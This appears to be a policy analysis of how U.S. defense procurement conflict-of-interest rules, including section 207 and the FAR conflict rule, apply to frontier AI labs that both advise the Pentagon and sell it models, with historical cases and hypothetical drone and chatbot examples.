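Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier out of defense work, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. The FAR Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing rules, has separately proposed a rule that would let individual agencies act under that law, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases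 multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

That dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a product, but it is also relevant to advice. A lab that refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons has a stake in how the Pentagon defines and tests them, even if it never bids on a contract for one.

Technology executives sometimes advise the government without any purchase being involved. In 2024 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company sat on a Department of Homeland Security board on AI in critical infrastructure. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. That June the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers to advise it, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief.

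Congress has encouraged this kind of advice. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what the military needs, to consider industry's views on commercially available technology (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). A lab can now tell the panel what its models could do for the military, knowing it may later sell the military those models.

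A June 2026 executive order added another channel by calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much influence the labs have over the tests of their own models.

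### Five questions that decide whether the bar applies

The bar keeps a lab from both advising and building only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Does the lab have a procurement contract to give the advice?
2. Is the advice SETA?
3. Is the program a major defense acquisition program, or one that officials expect to become major?
4. Is a company developing or producing a weapon system under that program?
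5. Is the lab, or an affiliate, a prime contractor or major subcontractor on the weapon?

The rules do not cover most of the labs' current dealings with the government. The four 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which are not procurement contracts, so officials did not have to include the SETA clause. They can negotiate a similar term, but the DFARS does not require one.

Whether the bar applies depends more on the form of the advisory agreement than on the form of the later sale. Suppose a lab advises a missile program under an other transaction agreement, then wins a conventional contract for the missile's software. The bar does not stop it, because its advisory agreement did not contain the clause.

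If the lab advises under a conventional contract and supplies the software under an other transaction agreement, it has signed the clause. The Pentagon could argue that the lab is helping to develop the weapon as a "contractor." The lab could reply that the word refers only to companies with procurement contracts. The purpose of section 207 favors the Pentagon's reading, but the rule does not address the point.

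The government can also generally give a company production work without another competition if it held one for the prototype agreement and the prototype succeeded. The 2026 defense act broadened a similar power over commercial purchases, as Crowell & Moring explains. If officials chose the original contractor by competitively reviewing proposals, they can award it follow-on production of any commercial product or service, whether or not it is innovative. A lab that helps an office work out its needs during the prototype stage may therefore never have to compete for the larger sale.

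The rules do not cover unpaid advice either. A lab employee on an advisory panel has no SETA contract, and neither does a lab that gives the government early access to a model. Ethics laws can require an individual adviser to stay out of matters that affect their employer's finances, but they do not stop the employer from bidding.

Companies can also influence the terms of a purchase through public comments. The General Services Administration, which manages many government-wide purchases, set AI-specific purchasing rules that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the rules include changes that industry groups had requested. Public comments are a normal part of rulemaking, and anyone can answer them, but AI companies have more reason than most to submit them. Section 207 does not apply to these comments.

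### When a lab's work counts as SETA

Much of a lab's work for the Pentagon falls outside the rule's definition of advice. A lab that adapts its own model for a command is doing design and development work, which the DFARS definition excludes. But the lab is doing tasks on the DFARS list if it tells the command how to compare rival models, which failures to test for, or what a system should cost.

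The same engineers may both develop a system and provide systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA). Suppose a lab builds a prototype that finds vehicles in drone video, and one of its engineers then proposes the maximum error rate the Army should accept in such a system. Building the prototype is development. Proposing the error rate looks like SETA if the Army will use that rate to judge other companies' systems. If the rate applies only to the lab's own prototype, the lab can reasonably call it part of the design.

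### What makes a program major

Under the Pentagon's 2020 instruction, a program is major if spending over its whole life exceeds either $525 million for research, development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in fiscal 2020 dollars. These figures correspond to $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, the amounts in the statute that the instruction implements. The Secretary of Defense can also designate a smaller program as major.

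A single $200 million award is well below both thresholds. Officials would have little reason to treat all four awards as one weapon program, because they cover four companies' prototypes for many different missions. Together the awards could reach $800 million, which is above the research threshold even after adjusting for inflation, but that total is a ceiling rather than an estimate of spending.

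An expensive AI project can also avoid major-program status because of how the Pentagon buys it. Projects on the separate pathway Congress created for software do not count as major programs unless a senior acquisition official specifically directs otherwise. The statutory definition also excludes projects on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathways, which Congress created to get equipment to troops within a few years. The Pentagon could therefore spend more than $525 million developing software that helps choose targets without triggering section 207.

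Commercial purchases usually fail the test because the government is licensing a finished model, often with no weapon program involved. Such purchases may become more common. Under the 2026 act, new "portfolio acquisition executives" will oversee groups of related programs and give priority to commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring. The section 207 bar still depends on individual programs, so if one lab's model serves a whole portfolio, officials may find it hard to tell which program the lab advised on, or whether that program was major.

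### When a lab is building the weapon

DFARS 209.571 does not define "weapon system." An armed drone that selects its own targets is clearly one, but a model that summarizes intelligence reports for the drone's operators probably isn't, unless officials buy it as part of the drone.

Whether the rules restrict a lab also depends on the size of its role. On a physical weapon, a lab is more likely to be a subcontractor than the prime contractor. If a drone maker with a $600 million development contract pays a lab $40 million for the model that identifies targets, the lab is not a major subcontractor, because its share is less than 10 percent of the contract and below the $55 million cutoff. Section 207 would let it supply the model and also advise the Army on how to test it. With a $60 million subcontract, the lab would have to choose between the two jobs or win an exception.

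The cutoff depends on price, which can be a poor measure of how much a weapon relies on its software. The lab's model might determine what the drone attacks but cost less than the drone's engines.

### Two hypothetical cases

In the first case, the Army plans to spend $5 billion on autonomous drones. It hires a lab under a conventional contract to draft the test requirements. The lab also wants a $60 million subcontract to supply the drones' AI model.

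In the second case, a Pentagon personnel office wants a chatbot for its staff and expects to spend $20 million on it. The office pays a lab to write the complete specification, and the lab then bids to supply the chatbot.

| Question | Autonomous drone | Office chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract for advice? | Yes | Yes |
| SETA? | Yes, drafting test requirements | Yes, writing a specification |
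| Major program? | Yes | No |
| Weapon system in development or production? | Yes | No |
| Lab a prime contractor or major subcontractor on the weapon? | Yes, at $60 million | No, there is no weapon |
| Does the section 207 bar apply? | Yes | No |

The drone case is close to what Congress had in mind in 2009. Suppose the lab's model recognizes vehicles well in clear weather but poorly in smoke. A test plan with few smoky scenes would make the model look more reliable than it is. The engineers might write such a plan in good faith, because they came to think of clear weather as the normal case while developing the model. The clause would bar the lab from the subcontract unless it received an exception.

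That protection depends on details that have little to do with bias. The bar would not apply if the lab wrote the same test plan under an other transaction agreement, or took a $40 million subcontract, even though the soldiers relying on the tests would face the same risk.

In the chatbot case, the lab might specify that the chatbot must read very long documents at once, knowing that few rivals' products can. The office would then pay for a feature it may not need and get fewer bids. These are biased ground rules, and FAR 9.505-2 would normally keep the lab from supplying the chatbot unless the agency waived the rule. If the lab had instead suggested the requirement in a free sales meeting, without an advisory contract, officials would have had to notice for themselves that it favored the lab.

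### The general conflict rule and its unfinished update

Subpart 9.5 of the FAR, the general conflict rule, covers many conventional contracts that section 207 does not. But it does not cover other transaction agreements, so neither rule applies to the four 2025 awards. Any protection against conflicts of interest under those awards would have to come from terms that Pentagon officials negotiated with each lab.

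Officials have been trying to modernize the general rule for more than 15 years. The government-wide revision under way in 2010 led to a proposal in April 2011, but agencies withdrew it in March 2021 because so much time had passed, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law in December 2022. It gave the FAR Council 18 months, until June 2024, to define the three types of conflict, add examples and write standard clauses that agencies could adapt. The Council missed the deadline, and the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and NASA, which issue the FAR together, published a proposal on January 15, 2025.

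The proposal would strengthen the rule. When a contracting officer expected a conflict, bidders would have to disclose what they knew about it and explain how they would deal with it. A separate clause would require the winning bidder to promptly report any new conflicts after the award. For example, an adviser that merged with a builder partway through a contract would have to tell the government, which the two standard SETA texts do not require.

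The proposed definition of impaired objectivity also covers "financial or other interests." Unlike Section 207, that wording could cover a lab that wants to limit autonomous weapons but has no plans to sell anything to the program it advises.

But the proposal would also narrow the rule's coverage of AI purchases. Subpart 9.5 applies to every kind of purchase, while the new version would exempt commercial products. The exemption does not mention commercial services that the government buys directly, so officials might have to decide whether a model run on a lab's own servers is a product or a service. A separate contract for advice on the purchase would normally be a service and stay covered.

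Subcontracts for commercial products or commercial services would be exempt. If a defense contractor built a system around a lab's standard model, the new subcontract clauses would not require the lab to disclose its conflicts.

The proposal would also let a contracting officer accept some risk of biased advice. Existing case law requires the officer to find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, the officer could hire the firm if the risk was low and manageable and the benefits outweighed it. The officer should still use other safeguards, particularly mitigation. The table compares this option with the two that already exist.

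| Option | Who decides | What the official must find |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to the SETA bar | Head of the contracting activity | The Pentagon needs the firm's expertise, and its advice will be objective |
| Waiver of the general FAR rule | Agency head, or an official no lower than the head of a contracting activity | Applying the rule would not serve the government's interest |
| Acceptable risk under the 2025 proposal | Contracting officer, unless the agency requires higher approval | The benefit outweighs the risk of biased advice, and officials can manage the risk |

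This option would make it easier to hire a frontier lab as an adviser. An official who thought only one lab understood a new type of model could easily conclude that its knowledge justified accepting some bias. The Federal Register notice also lists ways to avoid the problem, such as asking more than one contractor for advice. Asking more than one frontier lab might expose an obvious attempt to favor one product, but it would work less well where all the labs share an interest, such as persuading the government to buy more AI.

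The rule was still unfinished on July 20, 2026, when four senators from both parties wrote to Kevin Rhodes, the head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). They complained that nearly two years had passed since the deadline and asked for a timeline and a list of the remaining steps. By October, Rhodes had moved to a limited role helping to complete the wider FAR overhaul, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

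The overhaul has made the proposal's future harder to predict. Agencies first adopted temporary text through class deviations while the FAR Council prepared permanent rules. The February 2026 memo that reissued the DFARS text also required Pentagon contracting officers to use the temporary version of FAR Part 9, as the Department of War directed. That version only lightly edited subpart 9.5 and kept its examples.

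The 2025 proposal would have moved the conflict rule to FAR Part 3. The overhaul's temporary Part 3 omitted those changes, although the Council planned to issue a policy on them later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The Council proposed a permanent Part 3 on June 23, 2026. Hogan Lovells's summary of it mentions rules on personal conflicts, which concern individual employees, but not rules on organizational conflicts.

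On September 18 the Council proposed new versions of 16 more parts, including Part 9, with comments due by October 19. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the Council did not say when it would issue final rules. Wiley expects the last set of proposals before the end of the year, according to its tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The tracker also notes that some overhaul proposals have absorbed other unfinished rules, so the conflict rule could still advance that way. For now, the 2025 proposal is not binding, and Pentagon officers are working from the lightly edited version of subpart 9.5.

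The overhaul also includes a process for reviewing FAR rules at least every four years, according to the White House budget office (OMB 2026). The 2022 act gives the general conflict rule some protection, because it requires the FAR to include definitions, examples and clauses on organizational conflicts. But it lets the FAR Council decide how strict those clauses should be.

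## The case for barring advisers from building

The existing rules don't cover most of the frontier labs' dealings with the government, so tighter limits would probably require a new law or regulation. The simplest would bar a company from both advising on a program and selling to it, and no official could waive the ban. Several senators and watchdog groups wanted something close to that for weapons in 2009 and 2010, and much of their argument also applies to AI.

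### Who wanted a flat ban

The bill that Levin and McCain introduced in February 2009 barred advisers from any direct financial interest in the weapon or its components, with no exceptions. The Senate Armed Services Committee added the exceptions for separated affiliates and unique expertise in the version that the U.S. Congress printed that April. Within a week of the signing, Rutherford's *Conflict-of-Interest Provision In New Acquisition Law Spurs Concerns* reported that some watchdogs were frustrated that the narrower final law was not tougher.

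In June 2010, two months after the Pentagon published its draft rule, the Senate committee complained that the draft left a loophole for systems engineers to take part in production, according to The Government Contractor (2011), a legal newsletter. Four commenters also objected to the exception, and one comment cited the committee's views as evidence that Congress clearly preferred a ban, according to the notice of the final rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2010).

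In a July 2010 comment, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) urged the Pentagon to "preclude contractors from advising the DOD on weapons systems and then developing them." POGO also quoted Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who wanted decisions about what to buy "appropriately separated from the actual buy."

POGO supported the draft overall and noted the law's "limited exceptions" without objecting to them. It was more concerned with enforcement. It wanted officers to check bidders' statements about their conflicts against other sources, and violations to carry penalties ranging from fines to exclusion from government work. It also asked the Pentagon to publish contractors' disclosures and its own decisions and waivers, which would have let outsiders count the exceptions. The Pentagon left this publication requirement out of the final rule.

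### Why supporters thought safeguards would fail

The argument for a flat ban has three steps:

1. Advice shapes the requirement.
2. The requirement often determines who wins.
3. An official who knows less than the adviser can't tell when the advice is slanted.

Suppose an agency wants a new spy satellite and asks an adviser how sharp the pictures need to be. Very sharp pictures require a large mirror and a large spacecraft, which few companies can build. If the pictures can be less sharp, a group of small satellites that photograph the same place more often might be a better choice. If the adviser's parent company builds large satellites, the adviser's engineers can help the parent win by recommending sharper pictures, long before anyone submits a bid.

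The senators supported the third step with evidence from expert panels on the military's loss of technical staff, cited in their bill summary in the Congressional Record (2009) for February 23. The Army had essentially eliminated its organization for testing weapons during development, and parts of the Navy and Air Force had cut their testing staff by up to 60 percent. An office without test engineers has trouble spotting gaps in a test plan. The Air Force had also dismantled much of its systems engineering.

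The same weakness undermines mitigation plans, which work only if someone can tell when the company is breaking them. POGO added that the government often relied on contractors' own employees to identify conflicts. Under a flat ban, officials need to know who owns the adviser and who is building the weapon, but they don't have to judge whether a particular recommendation was honest.

POGO also cited a 2007 report by the Acquisition Advisory Panel, a government-appointed group, on why conflicts were becoming more common. The government was buying more services that depended on judgment, mergers had left fewer and larger firms, and umbrella contracts limited later orders to a small pool of companies. The Pentagon's 2025 AI awards likewise limit competition for task orders to four companies.

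One of the argument's two weak points is that its supporters did not measure the harm. In his speech introducing the bill, Levin said that the Pentagon's 95 major programs had exceeded their research and development budgets by an average of 40 percent. But he blamed unrealistic estimates, immature technology and changing requirements, and did not say how much of the overrun came from conflicted advice. Experiments on biased assessors, covered later, are better evidence that the incentive matters.

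A flat ban also leaves an adviser with some incentives to give biased advice. An independent adviser has no stake in which company builds the satellite, but it still earns money for as long as the program continues, so it may be slow to recommend cancellation. Officials who know too little to detect bias may also know too little to notice that their independent adviser isn't very good.

### Two builders sell their advisers

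Two large weapon builders sold their advisory units as the new rules approached. These sales are the best evidence against the objection that a ban would leave the government with nobody to advise it.

| | TASC | Enterprise Integration Group |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Northrop Grumman | Lockheed Martin |
| Buyer | Investors led by General Atlantic and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) | Veritas Capital |
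| Price | $1.65 billion | $815 million |
| Annual sales | About $1.6 billion | $626 million |
| Employees | About 5,000 | 1,800 |
| Agreement announced | November 8, 2009 | October 13, 2010 |
| Sale completed | December 2009 | November 23, 2010 |

In announcing the TASC sale, Northrop Grumman (2009) said it wanted to "align quickly with the government's new organizational conflict of interest standards." Lockheed Martin (2010) explained its decision to sell its Enterprise Integration Group by citing the government's "increased concerns about perceived organizational conflicts of interest," but did not concede that the group had ever given biased advice. Lockheed had set up the group 42 years earlier at the government's request and kept it cordoned off from the rest of the business. "We never had a firewall breach," Linda Gooden, the executive responsible for the group, said in Washington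 Technology's *Lockheed finalizes $815M sale of EIG division* (2010).

Gooden also said the sale made commercial sense. Under Lockheed the unit would have faced severe restrictions on which contracts it could bid for, and it would have shrunk, while a new owner could let it grow. The buyers evidently agreed that an adviser could do well without belonging to a builder, since they paid about one year's sales for TASC and 1.3 years' sales for Lockheed's unit. The Lockheed unit, renamed The SI Organization, advertised its independence from its first day, describing itself as "free from organizational conflict of interest (OCI) constraints" (The SI Organization, 2010).

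Section 207 was not the only cause of the sales. Northrop's finance chief told analysts that the company had been preparing for a possible sale for more than a year, according to Biesecker (2009), so the preparations began before Levin and McCain introduced their bill. Northrop was responding to where it thought its customers were heading, and it had already moved all its advisory work into a single unit at the start of 2009.

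One of those customers was the National Reconnaissance Office, the Pentagon agency that buys and operates US spy satellites. Less than a month after section 207 became law, the agency warned its contractors in a memo that a company with an unresolved conflict could not supply the related satellite or any major component, even as a subcontractor. According to press reports citing unnamed sources, Lockheed stood to lose up to $10 billion in business. The Enterprise Integration Group, which served the intelligence agencies, had annual sales of well under $1 billion.

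The timing also suggests that this stricter policy mattered more than the Pentagon's rule. Northrop sold TASC before the Pentagon had published even a draft. Lockheed announced its plan to sell on June 2, 2010, six weeks after the Pentagon proposed to make mitigation the preferred way to handle conflicts. If Lockheed had been reacting only to that draft, it could have waited to see whether a mitigation plan would be enough. The sales are therefore stronger evidence for a ban that companies expect their customers to enforce than for section 207 as the Pentagon eventually wrote it, with an exception.

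Other companies waited. Biesecker reported that L-3 Communications wanted to know what the final rules would require. In Nextgov's *Northrop's sale of business unit signals start of a divestiture trend* (2009), an industry representative said some firms were worried about selling too early.

Independence also let the government consult more of its advisers when choosing contractors. In 2009, one official complained to a reporter that the reconnaissance office had to send some of its best advisers out of the room during these decisions because a bidder owned their employer. TASC's engineers no longer had to leave after the company changed owners.

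### What happened to the two units

Private equity firms could own an adviser without building weapons, but they usually resell the companies they buy. Nextgov quoted the same industry representative on that risk, while General Atlantic said it meant to hold TASC for the long term. If a private equity firm also owned a company that makes weapon parts, the rule on affiliates would apply again.

In 2015 TASC's owners merged it into Engility, a services company that L-3 had spun off three years earlier. Science Applications International Corporation, Boeing's partner on Future Combat Systems, had split into two companies in 2013, and the one that kept the name bought Engility in 2019. It mostly sold services, but it had recently competed to build an amphibious vehicle for the Marine Corps.

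The SI Organization bought another services business in 2014 and became Vencore. In 2018 Vencore became part of Perspecta, a larger government technology contractor. Veritas Capital bought Perspecta in 2021 and combined it with Peraton, another company it owned. Peraton had just acquired Northrop Grumman's government IT services business.

The separation lasted for more than a decade in the sense that neither unit went back to its old parent or to another of the largest weapon builders. But both stopped being specialist advisers and became part of bigger contractors, which had many more products and services to sell and so more chances of a conflict. A ban that depends on ownership therefore needs someone to keep checking who owns each adviser.

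### What a flat ban would mean for the labs

A flat ban would stop an AI lab from selling models to any program for which it had set the tests, written the requirements or judged the candidates. In the hypothetical Army drone program, a lab that drafted the test requirements could not supply the AI model at any price. The ban would rule out even the $40 million subcontract that section 207 would allow, because the February 2009 wording had no minimum. To be effective, the ban would also have to cover other transaction agreements and unpaid advice, since the labs do much of their government work that way.

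A ban limited to one program at a time would be harsher on a lab than on a weapon builder. Lockheed could advise on a satellite it had no plans to build and then build a different one. A lab sells much the same model to everyone. If it helps the Navy decide how to test chatbots and the Army copies the test, the lab has helped set the terms for its own sale to the Army. Regulators would have to choose between a narrow ban that misses this conflict and a broad one that makes a lab give up either advising or most of its defense sales.

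Ownership would also be harder to sort out. Google has invested in Anthropic but does not control it, so the two are not affiliates under the FAR, and Google could advise on a program that buys Anthropic's models. The February 2009 wording, "direct financial interest," might cover Google's stake, but Google could argue that an investor's interest in a sale is indirect.

The government also restricts models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. A ban based on purchasing doesn't fit that case well, because there may be no sale for the adviser to lose. The closest equivalent would be a rule that no lab may write or apply the tests that decide whether a model can be released. The rule would exclude every frontier lab, because each would be either the company under review or its competitor. This goes much further than anything POGO or the senators proposed,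 since they always expected some qualified firms to remain.

### Whether a lab's expertise can be separated

Northrop and Lockheed could sell their advisory units because each had its own staff, contracts and customers. A frontier lab has no obvious equivalent. It learns how models fail largely by training them, and its testers rely on unreleased models, training records and a great deal of computing power. If a lab sold its testing team, the team would lose automatic access to all of these. The team's knowledge would also go out of date quickly, because labs replace their models much faster than the Pentagon replaces satellites.

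Labs also have different incentives from defense contractors. The contractors sold their advisory businesses because buyers would pay for them, and the engineers went on advising. A lab that had to choose would probably keep selling models and stop advising, since it often gives the advice away. The government would then lose the lab's advice without gaining an independent adviser.

Defense companies made a similar objection in 2009. The Lexington Institute's *Reconnaissance Office Conflict Rules Create Shortage Of Key Skills* argued that the satellite agency was cutting itself off from every company with real experience building spy satellites. On two big programs, the agency had approved only two companies to give technical assistance, and neither was a large satellite builder. The institute, a Virginia think tank, has received money from large defense contractors, so it had a stake in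 the question. Still, two companies is very few, and the agency had already made expensive mistakes with its newest satellites. An official defending the policy replied that there were plenty of other advisers, and named several independent firms and nonprofit research centers.

The institute's argument is hard to reconcile with the companies' defense of their firewalls. If Lockheed's firewall worked, its advisers had little contact with the engineers building its satellites, and should have lost little when Lockheed sold its advisory unit. If the advisers depended on that contact, the firewall can't have kept the two sides very separate. The companies could answer that an engineer might build satellites for ten years, then bring that knowledge to the advisory unit and never speak to the old team about work again. That is plausible, but such an engineer could also move to an independent firm.

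Engineers can leave a frontier lab in the same way, and some of what they know will still be useful. But they can't take the unreleased models with them, so the reply for satellites only partly works for AI.

A better reply is that a ban on advising doesn't have to stop a lab from sharing information. The government could require any lab that sells it a model to hand over its test results, describe known failures, and give outside testers full access. The lab would do this as a supplier, and someone else would decide what the results meant. In the drone case, the lab would tell the Army that its model often misses vehicles in smoke. An independent tester, who wouldn't need to know how to train a model, would then decide how many smoky scenes to include in the test and how many misses were too many.

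This would work for many ordinary tests, where the buyer can describe what it needs and count the errors. It would work less well for failures that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. If the lab trained its model on very little footage of vehicles under camouflage netting, its engineers might suspect that the model would struggle with them, but a tester who had never seen the training data might not. Full access would help only if the tester had the skill to use it and the lab didn't hold back anything important, and a lab with a sale at stake has a reason to answer only the questions it is asked.

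The Lexington Institute and POGO agreed that companies had to stay out of choosing a winner when they had an interest in the outcome. But the institute wanted companies to keep the earlier work, such as weighing one design against another, perhaps through semi-independent subsidiaries with their own boards and incentives. Supporters of a flat ban would answer that advisers can influence the choice of winner most during this earlier work. It may also be the work for which the government would find frontier labs hardest to replace. The harm from a ban would therefore depend largely on how many people outside the labs could do that work if they had full access to the models.

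## The case for letting frontier labs advise under conditions

Defense companies argued in 2010 that the government could keep its best-informed advisers while controlling their conflicts of interest. The fullest version of the argument is in a comment on the Pentagon's draft rule from CODSIA (2010), a council of seven industry associations. The council's members stood to lose business under a ban, but their argument is probably stronger for frontier AI than it was for weapons, because the company that trained a new model usually knows far more about it than anyone else.

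CODSIA objected that several contracting offices had begun making a company and all its affiliates pick one kind of work: early support, development and production, or other support. Contractors called this policy "choose your major." CODSIA thought contracting officers restricted a company's future contracts, rather than accept a mitigation plan, partly because they expected superiors and outside reviewers to second-guess any plan they accepted.

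Officials today who want lab experts close to government also worry about losing knowledge. The Pentagon office behind the 2025 AI awards wanted the labs' talent as well as their technology. If it had insisted on advisers with no stake in AI sales, it could not have used any frontier lab.

### Biased advice and uninformed advice

CODSIA argued that biased advice does harm only when officials act on it. It wanted the Pentagon to recognize an actual conflict only where circumstances "provide no protection to the government from acting on biased advice." It wrote that agencies have their own judgment and can weigh one adviser against another.

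In the drone case, suppose the lab's model misses 2 percent of vehicles in clear weather, 12 percent in smoke and 30 percent under camouflage netting (these figures are invented). The Army can use a test plan from an independent tester who doesn't know about the netting problem, or one from the lab, which knows about it but would prefer to test on easy scenes.

| | Vehicles missed | Share of scenes in combat | Independent tester's plan | Lab's plan |
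|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Smoke | 12% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Netting | 30% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **6.8%** | **4.5%** | **4.4%** |

Each overall miss rate is the average of the three scene types' miss rates, weighted by how often each type appears. If the Army will accept a miss rate of no more than 5 percent, the model passes both tests even though it would miss too many vehicles in combat, so the honest tester's result is almost as misleading as the lab's.

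However, the Army can correct the lab's test. The test gives a miss rate for every condition, so the Army can weight those rates by its own estimate of combat conditions and get an overall miss rate of 6.8 percent. It can't do the same with the independent test, which gives no miss rate for netting.

This is a good reason to keep the lab involved, but it only holds if the lab includes netting scenes in the test. A lab that could lose a $60 million subcontract has a reason to leave them out, and the Army would then have a biased and uninformed test. So the example is a better argument for getting the lab's knowledge of failures than for letting the lab write the test.

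### What each safeguard can do

In its draft rule, the Pentagon suggested setting up firewalls, giving certain tasks to a subcontractor, and sharing private information with all bidders, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon heads off organizational conflicts of interest* (2010). Companies also offer to disclose their conflicts or stay out of particular tasks, and agencies often rely on their own officials to check the work.

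| Safeguard | Type of conflict it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Unequal access to information | Both teams still work for the same company |
| Sharing information with all bidders | Unequal access to information | Officials can't share a competitor's trade secrets |
| Recusal from a task | Biased ground rules, impaired objectivity | Someone else must be able to do the task |
| Unconflicted subcontractor | Biased ground rules, impaired objectivity | The conflicted firm may still influence the work |
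| Disclosure | All three, but only as a warning | The firm describes its own conflict |
| Government checking | Biased ground rules, impaired objectivity | Officials must be able to spot slanted advice |

*Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the government-wide conflict rule proposed in January 2025, a firewall could include separate offices, restricted computer access, nondisclosure agreements and separate pay systems. In the drone case, a firewall could keep the lab's test engineers from passing rivals' data to its sales team. But the lab would still earn $60 million if its model passed and nothing if it failed, and the engineers would know even without leaked information that fewer smoky scenes would help their employer.

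In 2019, the Air Force rejected a firewall between two teams at a subcontractor because both teams would work for the same organization and have an incentive to benefit it. Leidos, a defense contractor, wanted to run a cloud computing program with the subcontractor, which was already advising the Air Force on overhauling its networks. That advice could affect how much work went to the cloud program. The subcontractor offered to separate the two teams and have staff sign nondisclosure agreements, but the Air Force excluded Leidos. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal auditor that also rules on contract disputes, upheld the decision in *Leidos, Inc* (2019).

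Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes a more recent dispute over a company that provided procurement support to the official choosing a contract's winner. The agency used a firewall to keep the company's support staff away from the competition. GAO still found that the agency had not adequately investigated whether the company's objectivity was impaired.

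The subcontractor in the Leidos case also promised to step aside if the Air Force asked it about the cloud program. The Air Force answered that it needed the company's advice on every part of the overhaul, and that it was unclear who would take over if the company stepped aside. The Air Force also doubted that a firm could advise on the whole network while knowing nothing about an essential part of it. A lab advising the Pentagon on its overall use of AI would have the same problem, because the lab's own models would come up constantly.

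GAO has accepted firewalls when a company also moves the conflicted task to a separate firm. The proposed rule *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (DoD, GSA and NASA, 2025) would also require that the conflicted company have no influence over how the other firm does the work. A lab could hand the drone tests to an independent testing company on those terms. But if the lab chose and paid the tester, the tester would have a reason to please the lab, so the Army would do better to hire the tester itself.

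Disclosing conflicts helps only if the disclosures are accurate. In 2025 Peraton, which had absorbed Lockheed's old advisory unit, won a contract to support an Army cybersecurity center. It was already helping the center's headquarters develop policies that the center had to follow. Peraton said in its proposal that it knew of no conflict, and later answered "No" when asked whether it advised headquarters on the center's operations. GAO found that these answers plainly conflicted with the terms of its contract.

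The contracting officer in the Peraton case also relied on the requirement that government officials approve the company's work. GAO ruled that approval does not by itself remove the risk of biased advice. An official can approve a biased policy without noticing the bias.

A month earlier, GAO had accepted government checks on a contractor's advice in a dispute over mobile command posts for the Air Force. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was bidding to build the posts. The winner would also have to advise on connecting them to command software that SAIC was already integrating under another contract. According to GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025), the Air Force planned six technical design reviews and kept the final say on SAIC's recommendations. The Air Force also changed the purchase so that the government would supply the software and no bidder could count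 it toward meeting a requirement.

Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) concludes from the two rulings that government approval can be part of a mitigation plan but is generally not enough on its own. The Air Force's plan was much more detailed than the Army's. But GAO asks only whether an agency's judgment was reasonable, so its ruling doesn't show that six reviews would have caught biased advice. Design reviews also need engineers who understand the system, so an agency that hires a lab because it has no such engineers can't rely on this safeguard.

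### Whether a lab could qualify for the exception

Suppose the lab in the drone case asks for the section 207 exception so that it can draft the test requirements and still supply the model. The head of the contracting activity can grant it only after finding that the Army needs the lab's expertise and that the lab's advice will be objective.

The need for a lab's advice is easy to show. The lab knows which scenes its training data lacked and which failures its engineers have already tried to fix. An outsider would need months to learn as much, if the lab allowed it. The official doesn't have to find that nobody else could do the work.

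Objectivity is much harder. For the second finding to be sound, at least four things would have to be true:

1. The advisers' pay, shares and promotions do not depend on whether the lab's model wins.
2. The lab's executives cannot direct or edit the advice.
3. The advisers still have enough access to the lab's models and records to know things that outsiders don't.
4. Someone outside the lab can check the advice well enough to catch a slanted test.

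The lab could try to meet the first two conditions by putting its advisers in a separate affiliate with its own board, staff and offices, like the one described in the Senate's 2009 bill. CODSIA wanted the Pentagon to accept such affiliates as a remedy for every type of conflict. It argued that officials shouldn't assume a company with many units will behave as if it had a single interest.

GAO took a stricter view in a 1995 case about Aetna, where it saw no basis for distinguishing a firm from its affiliates when the concern was impaired objectivity or biased ground rules. The Pentagon noted this when it published its draft rule in the Federal Register in April 2010. Shares are a particular problem for a lab, because if the advisers own stock in the parent company, a separate board and office won't remove their personal stake in its sales. They would have to sell the stock, or the lab would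 have to pay them another way.

The third condition makes the first two harder to meet, since advisers learn about a model by working closely with the people who train it. One-way access might help. The affiliate's staff could examine the lab's models and records, while the lab's executives would see the advice only when the Army did. But engineers who had helped build the model might still think of clear weather as normal.

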